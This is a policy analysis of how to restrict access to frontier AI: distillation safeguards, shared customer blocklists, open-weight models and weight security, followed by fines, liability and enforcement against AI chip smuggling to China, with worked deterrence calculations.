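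Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new safeguards cut the data harvested by copiers by 90–99%. The safeguards mainly protect transcripts of the model's reasoning, which Anthropic considers more valuable to a copier than final answers.

A copier that used to collect 150 million useful transcripts would still get 15 million after a 90% cut, but only 1.5 million after a 99% cut. The estimated reduction is based on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company does not know how long the safeguards will withstand new methods, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

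### When another provider accepts the customer

A developer can deprive a customer of important capabilities by refusing access to a model that is much better than any other. Refusal has less effect when several developers offer similar models, because the customer needs only one of them to agree. The US agencies report that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across several providers, partly to avoid detection.

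Suppose five developers offer comparable models, and each independently recognizes a prohibited customer 60% of the time. If each relies only on its own check, all five will refuse the customer only 8% of the time (0.6^5). If they share a blocklist, one detection is enough for all five to refuse, which will happen 99% of the time (1 − 0.4^5).

| Chance that all five refuse | Separate decisions | Shared blocklist |
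|---|---|---|
| Prohibited customer | 8% | 99% |
| Honest customer | Almost zero | 4.9% |

The shared list would also make one developer's mistakes apply at all five. If one developer wrongly refuses an honest customer, that customer can normally go to another, but with a shared list, almost 5% of honest customers would lose access to all five.

The 99% figure is too optimistic when customers are fraudsters. Developers that use similar checks will miss the same people, and a customer on the list can come back under another name. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing them as they were banned. A list would work better for real companies, which cannot keep changing their owners, directors and bank accounts.

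Downloadable models are a bigger problem, because no blocklist applies to them. According to The Tribune, a US government center rated GLM-5.3, by the Chinese developer Z.ai, the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, developed GLM-5.3 by extracting cyber abilities from leading American models. If so, Z.ai made those abilities available to anyone who downloads the model, including people the American developers would have turned away.

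Anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 25 of them, which would take four eight-chip servers costing about $1.6 million. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people use a large open model, but not for long if other companies host it. Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon's cloud service.

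A developer's refusal limits a customer roughly to the extent that its model is better than the best one the customer can get elsewhere. Neither the US rule of 2025 nor the voluntary review framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 tried to restrict open weights. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves them out.

### Comparing the safeguards

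Of the main safeguards, only usage monitoring can catch a customer who passes every check and then misuses the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates suspicious activity, identifies those responsible where possible, and bans the accounts involved. According to Clubic, Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. But each developer sees only its own traffic, so it might see nothing unusual in an account that is part of an obvious pattern across several companies.

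Developers can share those patterns without sharing customers' names. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes its findings will help other developers recognize similar activity. Sharing patterns is slower than using a live blocklist, but less likely to cut an innocent customer off from every developer's models.

A developer can require an authorized reseller by contract to check its customers, keep logs and cut off prohibited users. The threat of losing access to a popular model should motivate a small reseller to comply. The threat is less credible against a large cloud platform, which may bring in a big share of the developer's customers. Resellers without a contract aren't bound by these requirements at all. The US agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations", which sell access in places where American developers don't offer it. A developer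 has to find their accounts by monitoring, as it would with any other fraud.

Securing a model's weights protects against the worst single failure, which is theft. A developer can limit the damage from a fraudulent account by suspending it, but it cannot recall a stolen model. Dedicated machines, vetted staff and outside audits are expensive, though the cost depends mainly on how many places store the weights. A developer that keeps its best model in three buildings has less to protect than one that sends it to 30 cloud partners. These measures do not prevent someone from training a copy on the model's answers, and they no longer matter for a model once the developer publishes its weights.

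| Safeguard | Works best against | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blocklist | Companies with stable identities | Mistakes spread to every provider | New names and accounts |
| Usage monitoring | Accounts that turn to misuse | Staff, and customers' privacy | Each provider sees only part of the activity |
| Reseller liability | Careless authorized resellers | Customer checks and audits | Unauthorized resellers |
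| Weight security | Theft of the whole model | Secure buildings and vetted staff | Copying through answers |

### Errors and unequal access

Anthropic says its filter against copying has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If copying attempts are rare, many of the requests it blocks could still be legitimate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a copying attempt and the filter catches 95% of them. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 copying attempts and up to about 1,000 legitimate requests, so up to about half of the blocks would be mistakes.

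Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 24, to make repeated attempts more expensive. Clubic reports that legitimate users can be charged for requests that produce no answer, and that several developers had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic says the safeguards also cost it money, because it turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

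The people most likely to run into these checks often have the fewest alternatives. Anthropic now verifies educational, research and startup accounts more strictly. A professor at a well-known university can probably pass verification within a day, but an independent researcher in Kenya may lack a company registration or an identity document that the software accepts. Researchers who study how models reason may also lose access to the transcripts they need, because people trying to copy the models want the same transcripts.

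Approved-user programs raise a similar problem. A hospital in a poor country faces the same cyberattacks as an American bank, but it is less likely to have a relationship with an AI developer. If attackers can download a capable open model while the hospital waits for approval, the restriction may leave the hospital worse off. Developers could let national cybersecurity agencies or universities vouch for smaller organizations, but would then have to check the sponsors.

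As with rented chips, excluding customers by country or ownership also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. Some of these exclusions are unavoidable if the purpose is to deny a whole country's industry the best models, but not if it is to prevent cyberattacks, since attackers can come from any country. Developers also have a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, so outsiders have reason to ask which purpose a refusal serves.

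Users banned by a developer may never learn what triggered the ban, whereas government licenses come from an agency with published rules. Developers could give each banned user a general reason and a deadline for human review, and publish how often they reverse bans in each country. Fraudsters would appeal too, but an operator with 20,000 false accounts would struggle to find a different person to answer questions about each one.

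## Setting penalties and deciding who is liable

A fine deters a smuggler only if its size times the chance of having to pay it exceeds the profit from smuggling. That profit depends on the markup in China, where chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A smuggler who buys servers for $10 million and sells them for $15–20 million therefore makes $5–10 million, before freight and other costs.

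US law lets BIS fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $20 million if BIS used the purchase price. The expected fine would exceed a $5 million profit only if the smuggler's chance of paying it were above 25%, or above 50% for a $10 million profit. A fine of four times the value would halve those percentages.

The markup varies by deal. In one deal that Epoch lists, hardware worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million, and in another, hardware worth $50 million sold for $103 million.

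| Deal | Profit as a share of purchase price | Chance needed if the fine is twice the value | Chance needed if it is four times the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million | 28% | 14% | 7% |
| Any hardware sold at 1.5 times the price | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Any hardware sold at twice the price | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| $50 million of hardware sold for $103 million | 106% | 53% | 27% |

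The table treats the whole markup as one person's profit, but smugglers usually have to share it. If a freight forwarder earns 5% of the servers' value, a 2.5% chance of paying a fine of twice that value is enough to cancel the expected gain. The same fine therefore deters the helpers much more than the organizer, who can't move tons of servers without them.

### From detection to punishment

Even if investigators and journalists find about 25% of smuggled chips, as Epoch assumes, the chance of punishment is lower because prosecutors still have to identify the people involved, prove the case, bring the defendants to court and find their money. If half of the detected smuggling leads to charges against somebody prosecutors can bring to court, and half of those defendants pay, a smuggler's chance of paying is about 6%. At that rate, a fine of four times the value of the chips would cost the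 smuggler 25% of the purchase price on average, against a profit of 50–100%. The fine would have to be 8 to 16 times the value to remove the profit.

The known cases have stalled at different stages. Business Today reported that two years into its investigation of Megaspeed, the US government had announced no charges against the company, which denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors are also investigating Megaspeed's former chief executive but have not charged her, and she now lives in Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. In the Super Micro case, one of the three defendants is still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Another defendant's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei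 Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

Prosecutors in the EarthMade case allege that a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 servers in a $7.6 million order had gone to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). The alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024, and US agents arrested EarthMade's owner in October 2026. If the allegation is true, the Malaysian government had written notice of the diversion well over a year before the arrest.

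Large companies can delay punishment even longer. US prosecutors announced charges against Huawei in early 2019. A jury convicted it in November 2026 on 10 of 12 counts, including trade-secret theft and bank fraud, and the court will sentence it in September 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). None of those 10 counts was for chip smuggling, and Huawei plans to appeal. To a business that discounts future costs by 20% a year, a fine due in eight years matters less than a quarter as much as the same fine due today.

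Fines hardly work against shell companies. If a front company has $1 million in the bank, a $20 million fine costs it no more than a $1 million fine would. Hao Global, which pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, was a shell. In August 2025, prosecutors charged the operators of ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte. It was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in question, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Because owners who can form a company that quickly can also abandon it quickly, the government has to hold the owners liable or collect the money before the chips leave.

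### The legal maximums and the record

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets the main penalties. For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. BIS can also revoke the violator's licenses and ban it from exporting controlled goods.

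A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. For a large sale, the criminal fine is much smaller than the civil one, but a convicted smuggler also forfeits the goods, any property used in the crime and the gross proceeds. If the smuggler in the earlier example sold the servers for $20 million, forfeiture and a twofold civil fine would together cost $40 million. The chance of punishment needed to deter the sale would then fall from 50% to 25%.

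Prosecutors often add charges under other laws. EarthMade's owner faces up to 10 years for smuggling and 20 for money laundering on top of the export charge, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. A court could fine Hao Global up to twice its gross gain, and its owner, Hsu, faced up to 10 years in prison, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*.

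The largest recent settlements did not involve AI chip smuggling. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. Both are established American companies with plenty of assets. BIS collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025, more than its budget, according to Mangalorean. Other large manufacturers should notice penalties of this size, but a front company can't learn much from them about its own risk.

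By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling. The Commerce Department claimed an 18-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, so a few large settlements could explain most of the increase.

Few sentences for illegally exporting AI chips are public yet. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison, about 5% of the statutory maximum, for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). In an older case over chips with military uses, one defendant got more than five years in prison, while an associate who pleaded guilty to smuggling got 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Electrical Engineer Sentenced*).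 A year in prison may well deter a warehouse manager but might not deter someone who expects to make $10 million.

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Keith Self argued that current fines may not deter misconduct. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, agreed that higher penalties were "really key" and suggested that they could start at four times the value of the transaction, or even "dramatically higher". Congress would have to change the law, because the statute caps the civil fine at twice the transaction's value. A fourfold fine would clearly be a stronger deterrent for companies that can pay it, but would add little for companies that already can't pay the current maximum.

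### Who is liable after a resale

The statute covers a reseller that ships a server to China without a license and any supplier that knew of the plan. It also covers people who handle the goods later, including those who buy, store, finance, forward or service them while knowing of a violation.

| Who | When liable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or server builder | It knew of a planned diversion, or consciously disregarded a high probability of one | Proving what its staff knew |
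| Reseller that ships to China | It had no license for the shipment | Extradition and finding assets |
| Freight forwarder, warehouse or lender | It handled or financed the goods knowing of a violation | False papers may have deceived it too |
| Later buyer in China | It bought or used the goods knowing of a violation | US authorities cannot reach it |

The knowledge standard gives sellers a reason not to ask too many questions. A 2023 case shows how large a sale those questions can put at risk. Prosecutors allege that Tommy Shad English, acting for a supposed buyer in Thailand, ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a California company and signed a certification that the servers were not bound for China. He later paid more than $20 million toward the order. Before a compliance review, he asked the seller to add two associates to an email thread. The seller replied that one associate's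 company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread, according to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026).

Once a seller has written such an email, it can hardly claim ignorance. At a 10% profit margin, it would risk $17 million by asking. A seller that never held the review would keep the sale, and prosecutors would later have to prove that it had consciously disregarded the warning signs. The duty to follow up on red flags reduces this advantage, but the seller still decides how hard to look for them.

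The statute already holds some companies to a stricter standard. Anyone who makes a certification to the Commerce Department in connection with a license must report a change in the facts as soon as the available information would alert "a reasonably prudent person", so carelessness does not excuse a failure to report. The standard does not cover an ordinary domestic sale like Lenovo's to Hsu, because the seller never applied for a license.

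### A duty of care for manufacturers and distributors

Congress could require sellers to take reasonable care on every large sale of AI chips, including sales inside the United States. Jack Burnham argues in CyberScoop for stronger due diligence laws of this kind. He points out that current rules are meant to stop chips from leaving the country but do not block Chinese firms from buying them in the United States, so prosecutors can often charge smugglers only with evading customs.

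A fine also deters an ordinary seller more easily than a smuggler. A server builder with a 10% margin makes $1 million on a $10 million order, so a 5% chance of a fine of twice the order's value is enough to cancel the profit. The builder has a known address and money to pay the fine. Holding the seller liable for every diversion would be unfair, though, because it would be paying for somebody else's crime.

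A better rule would make the seller liable only if it skipped specified checks. For an order above $5 million, for example, the seller might have to identify the final user, see proof of a building with enough electricity, and later confirm that the servers had arrived there. A seller that made these checks would owe no penalty if a skilled fraud still deceived it. Hsu could have lied each time, but the seller would at least have had to ask where his 60 baseboards were before accepting his next order.

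### Deposits, lost supply, rewards and blacklists

A deposit works even against shell companies with no assets because the buyer pays it before delivery. Suppose a buyer of $10 million worth of servers leaves $2 million with a bank for three years and gets it back after proving where the chips are. At 8% simple interest, this costs an honest buyer $480,000, or 4.8% of the purchase price. A smuggler who always loses the deposit makes a profit of $3–8 million instead of $5–10 million. This lowers the chance of punishment needed for a twofold fine to deter smuggling from 25–50% to 15–40%.

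The deposit would have to be $5–10 million to remove the profit from smuggling without a fine, and many honest start-ups could not afford that. The buyer could get part of it back each year as the chips age and become less attractive to smugglers. A failed location check should lead to an inspection before anyone keeps the deposit.

Nvidia can cut off a customer faster than a government can. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns companies that a supplier can refuse to sell to them without any official notice or blacklisting. A cloud company that depends on new chips every year could lose its whole business this way, so the threat is serious even if the chance of detection is low. The threat means little to a front company set up for a single order. Nvidia could also be wrong about a customer, and the customer would have no court or agency to appeal to, so Nvidia should at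 least give reasons and review the decision quickly.

Loss of warranty can reduce the value of every smuggled chip, including those that nobody detects. But Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Nvidia already refuses to support or repair restricted products, and buyers have paid the markups anyway. Refusing repairs might do more if independent workshops also had to check serial numbers, though US authorities could not make workshops in China do so.

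Rewards for informants increase the chance that smugglers are punished. Doubling that chance from 6% to 12% would deter a smuggler as much as doubling the fine. A smuggling network needs drivers, warehouse workers and accountants, any of whom could report it. A tip helped agents find the relabeling operation in New Jersey. An informant who received 10% of a $20 million fine would get $2 million, probably far more than a warehouse worker could earn by staying quiet.

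A reward tied to the fine is worthless if the smuggler can't pay. BIS could instead pay informants from a common fund. Setting aside 5% of the $278 million it collected in fiscal year 2025 would have provided about $14 million. Rewards will also attract false tips, including from competitors, so BIS should pay only for information it can confirm. Informants in China would take a much greater personal risk than those in the United States, and money alone may not persuade them.

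Adding a company to the Entity List doesn't require a conviction or any collectible assets. The listing hurts a company that needs to obtain American technology under its own name, but the owners can start another company. BIS can also be slow to list companies. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The statute also allows BIS to issue temporary denial orders to prevent an imminent violation.

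In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025) argues that BIS relies too much on punishing violations after the fact. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, proposes placing about ten intelligence specialists at BIS to trace smuggling routes and shell companies. They could also help BIS act sooner in adding suspicious firms to its Unverified List of companies whose legitimacy it cannot confirm. This seems a sensible use of a small team, since stopping one large shipment does more good than fining a buyer that has already disappeared.

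### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, one of two bills that would change who is liable and for what, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It would give BIS a stronger legal basis for penalizing a data center that rents chips to a prohibited customer.

The Chip Security Act's location checks and reporting duty would make it harder for manufacturers to remain unaware of where their chips go. If Nvidia could no longer verify the location of 500 chips it had sold to one customer, it would have a specific reason to investigate before selling that customer more. Under the current knowledge standard, a manufacturer that doesn't collect this data can more easily claim it didn't know about a violation.

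### The effect on honest companies

Heavier penalties can make sellers refuse honest customers. Suppose a seller with a 10% margin thinks there is a 3% chance that a buyer is a smuggler, and expects to be fined whenever a buyer turns out to be one. A fine of twice the order's value would cost the seller 6% of that value on average, so it would accept the order. A fine of four times the value would cost 12%, so it would refuse, even though the buyer is probably honest. New companies in Malaysia or Thailand would probably suffer most, because sellers know the least about them. Protecting sellers that complete the required checks from penalties would remove most of this problem.

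Peters also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations. A company that discovers an old violation can report it or hope that BIS never finds out. If it sees a 25% chance of discovery, staying silent costs it a quarter of the fine on average, so reporting is cheaper only if BIS reduces the fine by more than 75%. This holds whether the full fine is two or four times the value of the transaction. Congress could therefore raise the maximum fine without discouraging disclosure, as long as companies can count on a large enough discount. The statute already lets BIS treat disclosure as a mitigating factor, but a published discount would be easier to rely on.

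Involving intelligence agencies could also discourage disclosure. Chung acknowledges that companies may fear giving these agencies access to their commercial secrets, and suggests keeping compliance reports separate from intelligence work.

### Prosecuting people for selling chips that later become legal

After President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, CyberScoop noted the tension between allowing these sales and prosecuting people for similar ones. A defendant's lawyer can ask a judge why selling an H200 deserves years in prison when the government now licenses the same sale. Prosecutors can reply that the smugglers lied about the buyer and avoided all the license conditions, but the chip will still seem less dangerous.

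Legal sales can also make smuggling easier to deter, because they reduce the markup smugglers can charge. The US government imposes a 25% tariff on chips that enter the country on their way to approved buyers in China. If Chinese companies could easily buy H200s at 1.25 times the normal price, smugglers would struggle to charge more, and a twofold fine would deter them even if they had only a 12.5% chance of paying it. However, the licensing conditions and volume cap make legal chips harder to get, and the policy does not cover the B200, which makes up a large share of recent alleged smuggling. Morrison Foerster expects legal sales to increase the pressure for enforcement, since BIS has to police the license conditions as well as the remaining bans.

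Burnham urges the administration not to drop prosecutions in exchange for trade concessions from China. The United States has made a deal over a criminal case before, agreeing in 2021 to end its case against the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, which allowed her to return to China. A 20-year maximum sentence will do little to deter a smuggler who expects similar treatment.
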